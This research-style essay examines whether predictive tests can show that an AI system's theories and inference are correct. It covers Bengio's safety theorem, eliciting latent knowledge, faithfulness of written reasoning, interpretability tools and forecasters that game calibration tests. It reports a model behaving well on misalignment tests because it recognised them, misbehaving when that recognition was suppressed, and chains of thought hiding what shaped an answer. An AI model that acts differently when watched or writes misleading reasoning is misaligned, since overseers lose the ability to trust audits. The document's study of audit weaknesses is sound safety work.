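| Faults remaining | Variance of a single prediction | New observations inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and inference | 4 | 95% |
| Theory only | 1.01 | 67% |
| Inference only | 7 | 99% |
| None | 4.04 | 95% |

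Repairing only one fault makes the forecasts worse, so a developer who judged each repair by its effect on single forecasts would reject both.

A check on whole datasets does better because each replicate uses a single draw of the mean for all 100 observations, so the spread within a replicate comes only from the theory. Nearly all replicates have a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.2, and the real value of 2 is clearly outside that range. A check on the mean would miss both faults. If the reviewer compares the mean of 100 held-out observations with the means of the replicates, the p-value will usually lie between 0.37 and 0.63, because the faulty posterior makes the replicated means vary far too much.

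The failed check on the spread does not show where the error is. Another system's theory might leave the standard deviation to be estimated, and faulty inference might estimate it at 1. Its simulations would look the same, but the error would be in its software rather than its theory. Reviewers can examine the inference separately by simulating data from known parameter values and testing whether the posteriors cover those values as often as they should.

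### Passing tests and trusting the next answer

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, objects more broadly to relying on tests. He imagines a program that multiplies integers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, Worden argues, this shows only that it works in those 120 cases. We trust a pocket calculator because we have a short theory of how it works, which implies that it can multiply any two integers, and the tests support that theory. Nobody has such a theory for a large neural network.

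This objection is overstated. If the reviewer drew the 120 cases at random from those that will come up in use, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 2.5%, however the program works. The objection is stronger when the program will face questions unlike the test questions, or when its rare errors occur in the cases where they do the most harm.

Worden's argument also counts against inspecting the network, because he believes that a usable theory of billions of connection weights is impossible. He proposes surrounding the network with a guardrail of conventional software that engineers can analyse.

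### Safety properties that forecasts may not reveal

LawZero's safety argument requires *consequence-invariant* training, which means that developers never favour one version of a Predictor because of the effects its predictions have on the world. This requirement is a broader version of the ban on choosing between Predictors by their accuracy after deployment.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that rises or falls by one at each step. The Predictor announces the probability of a rise, and any probability it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true one.

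Suppose one Predictor announces a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is 5 or less, and a 25% chance whenever it is higher. The number will hover around 5. A second Predictor always announces 50%, and the number wanders. Both are perfectly calibrated, but an auditor who ranked them by accuracy would prefer the first, which steers the number, because it would predict the direction correctly three times out of four.

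The formal definition of consequence-invariance uses relabellings of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. The Predictor's answers must stay the same under every such relabelling. In the example, one relabelling swaps up and down. A Predictor that pulls the number towards 5 fails because it has no matching pull towards −5. (A pull towards zero would pass, a limitation that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.)

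To catch a violation, an auditor has to find a relabelling that affects the events in question. This is easy with a number on a line but much harder with elections or markets. Bengio and colleagues write that the training requirement is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". They think it should be possible to design a training objective that satisfies it by definition. A reviewer would then need to see the training code and records. An audit on sealed old records cannot show how the Predictor behaves when it can influence the outcomes.

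Their safety theorem raises a similar problem:

Pr(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it, even behind a guardrail that withholds risky answers, raises the odds of a specified harm above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues group randomly initialised Predictors by their score on the training objective. They define R as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C as the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

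They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1% of Predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem does not assume that the errors are independent. That would be a poor assumption, since a single misconception about what harms people could produce all 10,000 errors.

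They also propose testing the claim that R is small by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but they concede that finding none would not prove it. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, and no feasible number of training runs could distinguish a share of one in a billion from the share in their illustration.

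### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system may also make accurate predictions while failing to report something it has worked out. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it *eliciting latent knowledge*. In their example, an AI predicts what a security camera will show in a vault that contains a diamond. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. To predict the footage, the AI may have to work out that the diamond is gone, but the correct prediction is still an image of a diamond.

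Training the AI to answer "Is the diamond there?" may not help. If the trainers see only the footage, they will give the same marks to an AI that reports what it has worked out and to one that reports what a person watching the footage would conclude.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. Because their training data distinguish facts from reports, a user can ask the Predictor whether the diamond is there, rather than what an observer would say. Whenever the data contain a claim, training also requires the Predictor to estimate whether the claim is true. This will work only if the Predictor learns to interpret factual questions correctly in areas where it has seen few confirmed facts. They treat that as an assumption researchers still have to test.

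The rest of their answer relies on the Explainer's statements, because the final answer has to follow from the probabilities that the Predictor assigns to them. For example, suppose the Explainer suggests that someone has blocked the camera, and the Predictor gives these probabilities:

- someone has blocked the camera: 10%
- the diamond is gone, if someone has: 90%
- the diamond is gone, if nobody has: 1%

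The probability that the diamond is gone must then be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 10%. If the Predictor's direct answer is 1%, its numbers are inconsistent, and training penalises the inconsistency. Training therefore discourages explanations that sound good but do not support the answer. An auditor could do the same calculation to check for this inconsistency.

But probabilities can be consistent and still wrong. Bengio and colleagues also accept that the network may contain information that cannot be expressed in its verbal output. In the worst case, part of the network could produce coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that this would take a coordinated pattern of errors, which they expect to be rare. The argument therefore depends again on the claim about R, which tests can refute but cannot prove.

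### What black-box tests have missed

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access, in which auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to have access to a model's weights and internal activity, and to information about how the developer built it. Researchers have since found cases where testing only the outputs gave the wrong impression.

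*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it while the model was running. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The true rate could be higher, since the subtraction only partly removed the model's ability to recognise tests. A system that recognised a predictive audit could similarly give honest forecasts during the audit but not afterwards.

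Another case is "unlearning", or training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines public models that other researchers had trained to forget material on cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A reviewer who saw only the models' lower test scores could easily have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

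### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

These cases show that outputs can mislead, but inspection can too. The easiest thing to inspect is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many language models write out before answering. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

A common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model then switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers can check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models' rates of disclosing that they had used the hint were often below 20%. A reviewer who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

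A more encouraging study, cited in *Lie to Me* (2026), found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, which is how well a reader can spot problems from the reasoning. A chain of thought may contain nothing false and still omit the factor that mattered most to the answer.

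The faithfulness of written reasoning seems to depend on the difficulty of the task. According to the research that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. In a long calculation, for instance, the text may hold intermediate results that the model uses later. On easier questions, the model may settle on an answer early and then keep writing reasoning that doesn't affect it.

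Hint experiments mostly use multiple-choice questions that a model can often answer without writing anything down, so they may understate how faithful the reasoning is on harder problems. This is somewhat reassuring for a reviewer checking a complicated theory. But models are getting better at solving hard problems without writing down the steps. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

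Researchers can test a model's stated reason for a decision by changing the factor it cites. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes such a test. If a model approves a loan and cites the applicant's high income, the reviewer submits the same application with a low income. If the model still approves the loan, income was probably not decisive. The test audits the model's reasoning by treating the explanation as a theory of the model and checking its predictions. It needs no access to the network's internals.

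### What reading the internals can deliver

A reviewer with deeper access can look at a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The difficulty is interpreting them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to help:

1. The first copy turns an activation from the original model into a written description.
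2. The second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The method found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The researchers corroborated these findings using other methods. AI agents given the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

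The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description, so a description could contain the right information in misleading words. The reviewer also relies on two more neural networks to explain the first. Corroborating the descriptions by other methods is therefore important.

Individual neurons are another source of evidence. Shone and Dunlap found that comparing a model's neurons before and after additional training helps an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

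None of these tools fully explains how a network reaches an answer. Nanda and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards more immediate problems. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, which now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

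A reviewer can therefore inspect a model's internals for particular problems, such as the model recognising when it is being tested. But current tools are not close to tracing a network's calculation well enough to check that it has computed a posterior correctly.

### Running the theory again

To check the inference without reading the network, a reviewer can use independent software to compute the posterior from the written theory and the data used for fitting, then compare it with the network's posterior. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* recommends this kind of comparison where a trusted conventional method exists.

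In the example with two faults, it separates them:

1. Independent software applies the theory to the 100 observations and gives a posterior variance of 0.01 for the mean. The AI system gave 3, so its inference is wrong.
2. The reviewer simulates new data using the correct posterior. Single predictions now have a variance of 1.01, compared with 4 in the real data, so the theory is wrong too.

This comparison uses the real observations and can catch errors that tests on simulated data miss. If inference ignored the data and always returned the prior, it would pass a standard calibration test on simulated data but fail this comparison.

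The reviewer may not need a complete second analysis. If the system supplies its posterior draws and the probability density it assigned to each, the reviewer can compute a weight for every draw:

weight = prior × likelihood / density assigned by the system

If the inference is correct, all the weights are equal. In the example they are so unequal that 1,000 draws carry about as much information as 80 draws from the correct posterior. This shortcut can fail if the system's draws miss part of the posterior, because reweighting cannot restore values the system never drew.

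Rerunning the theory also tests whether the system's predictions came from the theory it wrote down. If correct inference from the written theory gives different predictions, either the system's inference is wrong or it is not predicting from that theory. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a different theory might give the same predictions.

This approach deals with the confusion between theory and inference, but not with hidden knowledge or steering. It also needs a theory precise enough to run as code, since two programmers could write different models from the same paragraph of prose. The independent software can also give wrong results, for example if it stops before its estimates have settled.

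The largest obstacle is computing power, because a reviewer would face the same infeasible calculations that led Bengio and colleagues to use neural networks. Exact calculation may still be possible on small problems, such as working out which of a few causes made the grass wet. A network that gets these wrong has faulty inference, but one that gets them right may still fail on the large problems the developer built it for.

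## Whether accurate predictions show that a theory is right

Even if a system's inference is flawless, its theory can predict every observation correctly and still be wrong, because a different theory may make the same predictions. Critics see this as a basic limit on predictive audits. Defenders reply that two theories usually differ in some of their predictions, and that the auditor should test those.

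### Two theories with the same predictions

Suppose two quantities, X and Y, each follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.8. One theory holds that X causes Y:

X ~ N(0, 1), Y = 0.8X + noise

The other holds that Y causes X:

Y ~ N(0, 1), X = 0.8Y + noise

In both theories, the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.6. The theories imply the same joint distribution, so they assign the same probability to every possible set of observed pairs. No check on observed pairs can favour either theory, even with held-out data or a million more pairs. Such theories are called *observationally equivalent*.

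The theory that X causes Y and the theory that Y causes X predict different results when an experimenter intervenes. If the experimenter sets X to 2, Y will average 1.6 if X causes Y, but will still average 0 if Y causes X, because changing X then has no effect on Y. A third theory, that X and Y share a hidden cause, fits the observed pairs equally well.

| Theory | Average Y when X happens to be 2 | Average Y when someone sets X to 2 | Average X when someone sets Y to 2 |
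|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Hidden common cause | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Setting X does not separate the last two theories, so the experimenter would have to set Y as well.

The equivalence is exact here because all the distributions are normal. With other kinds of noise, the observed pairs usually contain some evidence of a linear relationship's direction. A reviewer who relied on that evidence would also be assuming that the relationship is linear.

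### The reply that experiments produce predictions too

Defenders answer that the result of an experiment is an observation like any other. The AI can forecast Y before anyone sets X to 2, and the reviewer can then compare the forecast with the result. Five independent runs would usually favour the right direction by more than 100 to one.

The experiment would still be needed even if we could inspect the AI's reasoning. Inspection might reveal which theory the AI holds, but not which direction is correct, because the AI's data may fit both directions equally well.

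The defenders are right that the fault lies in the data, not in auditing by predictions, but the data can be fixed only when someone can run the experiment. Nobody can set a country's inflation rate at random or rerun the past. The untested predictions are also the ones that matter most to anyone who acts on the theory. If a government raises X in order to raise Y, the policy will fail if Y causes X instead.

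Even where experiments are possible, nobody can run all of them. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, note that without a correct causal model, no statistical procedure can guarantee accuracy in arbitrary new settings. They instead define a family of settings in advance and test a random sample. They varied the rules of a simple strategic game to produce 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people each play one. The accuracy they measured applies to the whole family, with a margin of error, but not to games outside it. An auditor could sample interventions in the same way.

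### Finding out in advance whether a check can separate two theories

A reviewer can learn whether a check can tell rival theories apart without looking at the held-out data. Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2021) simulate data from one fitted model and apply the check designed for another. If the simulated data pass, real data that pass the same check are no evidence for the second model over the first.

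Their main example uses points on a plane that fall into three clusters. They fitted models with one, two, three and four clusters and held out some of the data for checking. All four models passed their own checks, even the one with a single cluster. The p-values for the models with three and four clusters were 0.42 and 0.45, which give no reason to prefer either model.

The cross-checks were more informative. Simulations from the models with one and two clusters failed the check for three, so the third cluster captures something that the simpler models miss. Simulations from the three-cluster model passed the check for four, because the fourth cluster had only split one of the real ones.

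This shows that the extra cluster makes no difference to the quantity the check measures, but it does not prove that the four-cluster model is wrong. Moran and colleagues then choose three clusters for simplicity. The method can also compare only models that someone has thought of.

In the example with X and Y, simulated pairs from either theory would pass any check designed for the other, but simulated experiments with X set to 2 would not. A reviewer who ran both kinds of simulation would learn, before using any sealed data, that the audit needs an experiment.

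### Passing with a false assumption

A model can also pass because its simulations never use the assumption that is wrong. Dutta and Moran show this with a model in which two hidden numbers, plus some noise, produce ten measurements. The model assumes that the hidden numbers follow a standard normal distribution, but they simulated the data using hidden numbers that fell into two clusters, with 70% of cases centred on (3, 3) and 30% on (−1, −1).

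After fitting the model to 5,000 observations, Dutta and Moran generated new data in two ways:

- They drew hidden numbers from the assumed normal distribution. The resulting simulations failed the check in nearly all of 500 trials.
- They took another 5,000 real observations, inferred the hidden numbers behind them, and drew from those. The p-values were close to uniform, as they would be for a correct model.

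The distribution of inferred hidden numbers is called the *aggregated posterior*. Using it works here because the noise is small, so the measurements almost determine the hidden numbers regardless of the model's assumption about them. In effect, the procedure replaces the false assumption with a distribution estimated from the data.

Dutta and Moran count this as a success, because they want to check whether the whole procedure generates realistic data. An auditor judging the theory should ask for simulations drawn from the theory as written, which in this case would have exposed the error.

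### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Neural networks make the problem harder because they can predict well without any written theory. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a gravitational force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws.

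A transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of network used in language models, was trained on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. In solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. A reviewer who checked only positions would have found little wrong with the model.

Vafa and colleagues then retrained copies of the network on small datasets for new tasks. In each of 100 datasets, the right answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine how the planets move next under Newton's laws. A network that relied on these quantities should give similar answers for orbits where the quantities are similar. This network often gave different answers for such orbits, and similar answers for very different ones.

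They also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using 10,000 solar systems. They applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions for five separate samples. The search found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so the force did not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities as direct inputs, the search found the correct law every time.

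Experiments with the board game Othello produced a similar result. Networks trained on records of games predicted a legal next move about 90% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues retrained them to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The original training had done little to make the networks distinguish between boards with the same legal moves.

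Critics of predictive checks can cite this study as proof that accurate prediction is not understanding, but defenders can cite it too, because Vafa and colleagues found the failure by testing predictions on new tasks, without interpreting the network's internals. To run such a test, a reviewer would need a theory in mind, such as Newton's, and permission to retrain the network, which is much more access than a file of simulations provides.

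*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training, and simplified the problem to one planet orbiting a fixed sun. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. To find out what the network had learned, they measured how well a linear formula could recover physical quantities from its internal activity, with a score of 1 meaning perfect recovery.

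| Past positions visible | Recovery of the gravitational force | Recovery of the ellipse's shape | Accuracy of long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | Lower |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | Higher |

Under Newton's laws, an orbiting body's last two positions are enough to predict its next one. A network restricted to two positions represented the force almost perfectly. A network with 100 positions represented the ellipse instead, yet it predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one that represented Newton's force less well.

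Kepler's ellipses are also correct for a single planet orbiting a fixed sun, because they follow from Newton's laws in that case. The two accounts therefore make the same predictions for these orbits. Their predictions should differ after an intervention that knocks the planet off course. The planet's two latest positions will soon be enough to predict the next one again, but an ellipse fitted to the whole history would mix positions from the old and new orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network will perform better in unfamiliar situations.

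### The dispute over Centaur

Psychologists are having much the same argument about Centaur, a model of human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by training a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on participants whose choices they had left out of the training data. Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, compared with about 57% for specialised cognitive models and 56% for the original Llama.

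Centaur also did better than the cognitive models when Binz and colleagues changed the experiments. In one new version, magic carpets replaced the spaceships in the story, and in another, participants had three options instead of two. In a test similar to a predictive check, Centaur generated its own sequences of choices in a gambling task and earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. Binz and colleagues regard such a model as a first step towards a unified theory of cognition.

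*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition, and would probably do well on any data with statistical regularities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that comparing outputs could rate a system that thinks and one that does not as equivalent. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model never faced severe tests and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions.

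Two sets of experiments tested where Centaur's accuracy comes from. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of it to patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models even when the text described no task, but did worse than them on some other tasks when the researchers removed the history of choices.

Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and altered the text in three ways:

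- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur again won on all four tasks, though a model that obeyed the order would have predicted people's choices badly.
- They removed everything except the choices. Centaur won on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions. But Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so the text must have contributed something.

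The result with "J" is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict what people will do, and the text still showed people giving other answers. A good forecaster would have noticed that they were ignoring the instruction and ignored it too.

In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute says the new study shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the wider research programme, partly because it covers only four tasks. That seems fair. Centaur's predictions are still accurate, but they do not show that it models how people understand and carry out a task.

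### Whether a written theory earns its score

Liu and Ding's approach suggests a test for systems in which an opaque scorer judges readable theories. The scorer might ignore the sentence that states the theory and predict the data from its own knowledge. The theory would then get credit for predictions that did not depend on it.

A reviewer can test for this by having the same scorer rate the same held-out data given the sentence stating the theory, a paraphrase of it, its negation, and a blank.

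Suppose the theory is "each value usually repeats the one before", and the held-out data are a sequence of 20 ones and zeros with 16 repeats and three switches, as in the coin example. One scorer follows the theory and gives each repeat a 75% chance. If it is given a blank instead of the theory, it treats the values as tosses of a fair coin. Another scorer has learned from earlier data that values in such sequences tend to repeat, so it predicts repeats whatever theory it is given. The table shows the probability each scorer assigns to the data, relative to the probability under a fair coin.

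| Text given to the scorer | Scorer that follows the text | Scorer that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| "Each value usually repeats the one before" | 82 | 82 |
| "Neighbouring values tend to match" | 82 | 82 |
| Blank | 1 | 82 |
| "Each value usually differs from the one before" | 1/19,000 | 82 |

The stated theory gets the same score from both scorers, so only the other rows reveal the difference.

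The blank alone is not enough, because a scorer might already predict the clumps without a theory and still adjust its predictions to any theory it receives. It would give 82 for the blank and 1/19,000 for the opposite theory. The stated theory would be redundant for this scorer, but its score would be genuine. If the paraphrase did much worse than the original, the scorer would be responding to the wording. If the theory and its opposite both beat the blank by the same amount, the scorer would be responding to the topic of the sentence, not its claim.

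The last row of the table uses an opposite theory because a literal negation is too vague. "Values do not usually repeat" fits both a fair coin and constant switching, so the reviewer could not say what score to expect. Specific rival theories are better, especially if ordinary software can calculate how probable the data are under each.

A scorer that ignores theories would be especially harmful in a system like the 2025 Scientist AI, whose prior favours short theories. If every theory gets the same likelihood, the posterior equals the prior, and the shortest theory ranks highest whatever the data are. The system's forecasts could still be excellent if they came from information in the scorer itself.

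Passing the test establishes only that the score depends on the theory's claims, not that the theory is true. Even a perfect scorer would give "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" identical scores on observed pairs of X and Y.

### Experiments with written theories

Manning and Horton tried parts of this test by using written theories to make a language model, GPT-4o, predict how people play games. In the original game, each of two players asks for an amount between 11 and 20, and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. The theory was that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. They wrote instructions for different levels of reasoning and chose the mixture that best matched existing data.

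They compared these theory-based instructions with a baseline, GPT-4o without extra instructions, and with prompts that had no scientific basis for this game, such as descriptions of historical figures or personality types, or instructions to pick particular numbers. After the same kind of fitting, the unscientific prompts sometimes matched human choices in one version of the game but failed in others. In four new games, the theory-based instructions reduced prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with the baseline, while the unscientific prompts often did no better than the baseline or did worse. In the sample of 1,500 games, the theory-based version assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the baseline did.

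This is good evidence that a written theory can contribute to a language model's predictions. The unscientific prompts were fitted too, so fitting does not explain the result. But the experiment included no paraphrases or opposite theories, so it does not show how closely the model followed the theory's claims.

Manning and Horton also explain why held-out data from a single setting may not be enough. Suppose people asked to share $20 with a stranger offer between $6 and $9. The instruction "you randomly offer between $6 and $9" will predict held-out offers very well, perhaps better than "you are self-interested but fair". But only the second instruction makes sense when there is $5 to share.

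*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how much an explanation helps another model make predictions. In each of ten simulated scientific problems, an AI "scientist" runs up to ten experiments and writes a short explanation. A "novice", a language model that has not seen the experiments, then makes predictions from the explanation. This separates the information in the explanation from anything the scientist learned but left out. The language models of the time struggled, and letting the scientist write and fit statistical models did not reliably help.

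However, the novice also has background knowledge, so its predictions with an explanation must be compared with its predictions without one. This comparison is especially important in two of the ten problems, where a language model simulates the human participants and the novice may share its tendencies. *Model Discovery Agent* omits both problems on the grounds that they test a language model's preferences rather than the discovery of a mechanism.

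Scoring methods can also fail to detect a bad theory. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests methods for scoring short descriptions of what a neuron in a network responds to. The researchers made correct descriptions too narrow or too broad and checked whether the scores fell. Most of the methods failed at least one test. A reviewer should therefore try a scoring method on theories with known faults before trusting its score for a new one.

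### What results would settle the question

Researchers could directly measure how often false theories pass by using simulated worlds such as those in BoxingGym, where they know the true mechanism. AI systems would study each world and submit a written theory, along with a program that simulates data from that theory. One group of auditors would test the submissions only on held-out observations. A second group would also test them on randomly chosen interventions and swap the theories given to any opaque scorer. A third would do all of this and also inspect the AI systems' reasoning and internals.

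The critics' case would be much stronger if many false theories passed the second group's tests but the third group caught them. If hardly any passed, or if inspection also missed those that did, the defenders would have shown that good predictive tests are enough for problems of this kind. In some of the worlds, wrong theories would have to fit the passive data perfectly, as with X and Y. Otherwise the first two groups would look more alike than they should.

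A similar experiment could test the opaque scorers. Researchers would write true and false theories for many datasets, calculate the correct likelihoods with ordinary software, and compare them with the scorers' likelihoods. Most importantly, they would check whether a scorer correctly gives false theories low scores even when it can produce the right answer without being given a theory.

Experiments of this kind cannot decide between theories that make the same predictions about everything observable. If nobody can set X or Y, the auditor should report that the data fit both X causing Y and Y causing X, even if the AI's written theory mentions only one.

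## Whether a forecaster can pass the tests without knowledge

A pass also means little if the forecaster chose the predictions to suit the test. Any forecaster who knows in advance how a reviewer will judge the forecasts can try this, and it can work even if they know nothing about the events. Much of the dispute over predictive audits depends on which tests are vulnerable to this.

### Calibration without knowledge

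Suppose a tester only checks that the average forecast matches the share of ones. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a rule that always passes:

- If the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of ones so far, forecast 100%.
- If they add up to more, forecast 0%.
- If they are equal, forecast 50%.

On the twenty ones and zeros from the first section, these forecasts add up to 7.5, and there are seven ones. The two totals differ by exactly one half on any sequence, however long. If the values alternate, every forecast after the first is completely wrong, but the average still matches.

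A calibration test would catch this, because it groups the forecasts and checks how often a one followed a forecast of 100%. No fixed rule can pass a calibration test on every sequence. The literature treats forecasting as a game against "Nature", meaning whatever produces the data. *U-Calibration* (2023) points out that if Nature can work out the next forecast, it can produce a zero whenever the forecast is 50% or more and a one otherwise.

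*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can get around this by choosing each forecast partly by chance. The forecasts can then be calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes are. Nature may know the method and every past forecast. Only the forecaster's random draw is hidden from it, as *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) explains.

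Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the result on the grounds that it "cannot be true". Hart's own proof is short:

1. Suppose the forecaster knew Nature's strategy. They could then announce the true probability of rain each day, rounded to the nearest 10%.
2. On days with a forecast of 70%, the true probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough days, chance moves the frequency of rain by at most another five points or so. It will therefore be between 60% and 80%, within ten points of the forecast.
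3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy Nature could use. The number of days and the number of possible forecasts are both finite, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. It implies that one randomised strategy does equally well against all of Nature's strategies.

The last step is surprising because it is not valid in general. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The step works here only because the forecaster can randomise.

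Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee an expected calibration error of at most 1/N. For an error of at most ten percentage points, 1,000 days are enough, and for one point, a million days, or about 2,700 years. The method in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* requires very little randomness, because it chooses randomly between two nearly equal forecasts and so makes only the last digit unpredictable.

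Calibrated forecasts can also be nearly useless. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine that it rains every other day. One forecaster predicts each day correctly, while another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their Brier scores (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) are 0 and 0.25. The second forecaster may know which days it will rain, since a deliberately vague forecaster can pass a calibration test, as *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows.

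Requiring a Brier score well below 0.25 to exclude forecasters without knowledge would also exclude a forecaster who says 50% every time because they know the events are like tosses of a fair coin, if that is what the events are like.

### Tests that must pass the truth

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem is not specific to calibration. The theorem covers any test that meets three conditions:

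- The tester reaches a verdict after a fixed number of observations.
- The verdict depends only on the outcomes and on the forecasts actually made.
- A forecaster who announces the true probabilities is very likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are.

For any such test, an ignorant forecaster can randomise forecasts and be just as likely to pass, whatever sequence occurs. The proof again uses a game against Nature, in which announcing the truth is a good reply to each of Nature's strategies.

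Olszewski and Sandroni removed the time limit. The forecaster submits a complete theory at the start, and the tester can reject it at any later date. The test is *future-independent* if each rejection depends only on the outcomes and forecasts up to that date. Under such a test, the tester could not reject a theory today because it implies that rain tomorrow would be followed by rain the day after. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any future-independent test almost as reliably as an informed one. Shmaya (2008) extended the result to tests that may need an infinite sequence to produce a result.

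Fines do little to deter ignorant forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a tester who pays for a theory and fines the forecaster if it later fails. An ignorant forecaster will accept any terms that an informed one would accept, even when considering only the worst data that could arise.

All these results assume that the forecaster knows the test. They imply only that the forecasts have the property the tester checks, not that the forecasts are close to the truth.

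### Asking for the whole theory in advance

A reviewer who runs a posterior predictive check on sealed data has more information than Sandroni's tester. The forecaster supplies a distribution over whole datasets before anyone opens the real one, so the reviewer can see what the theory implied about datasets that never occurred.

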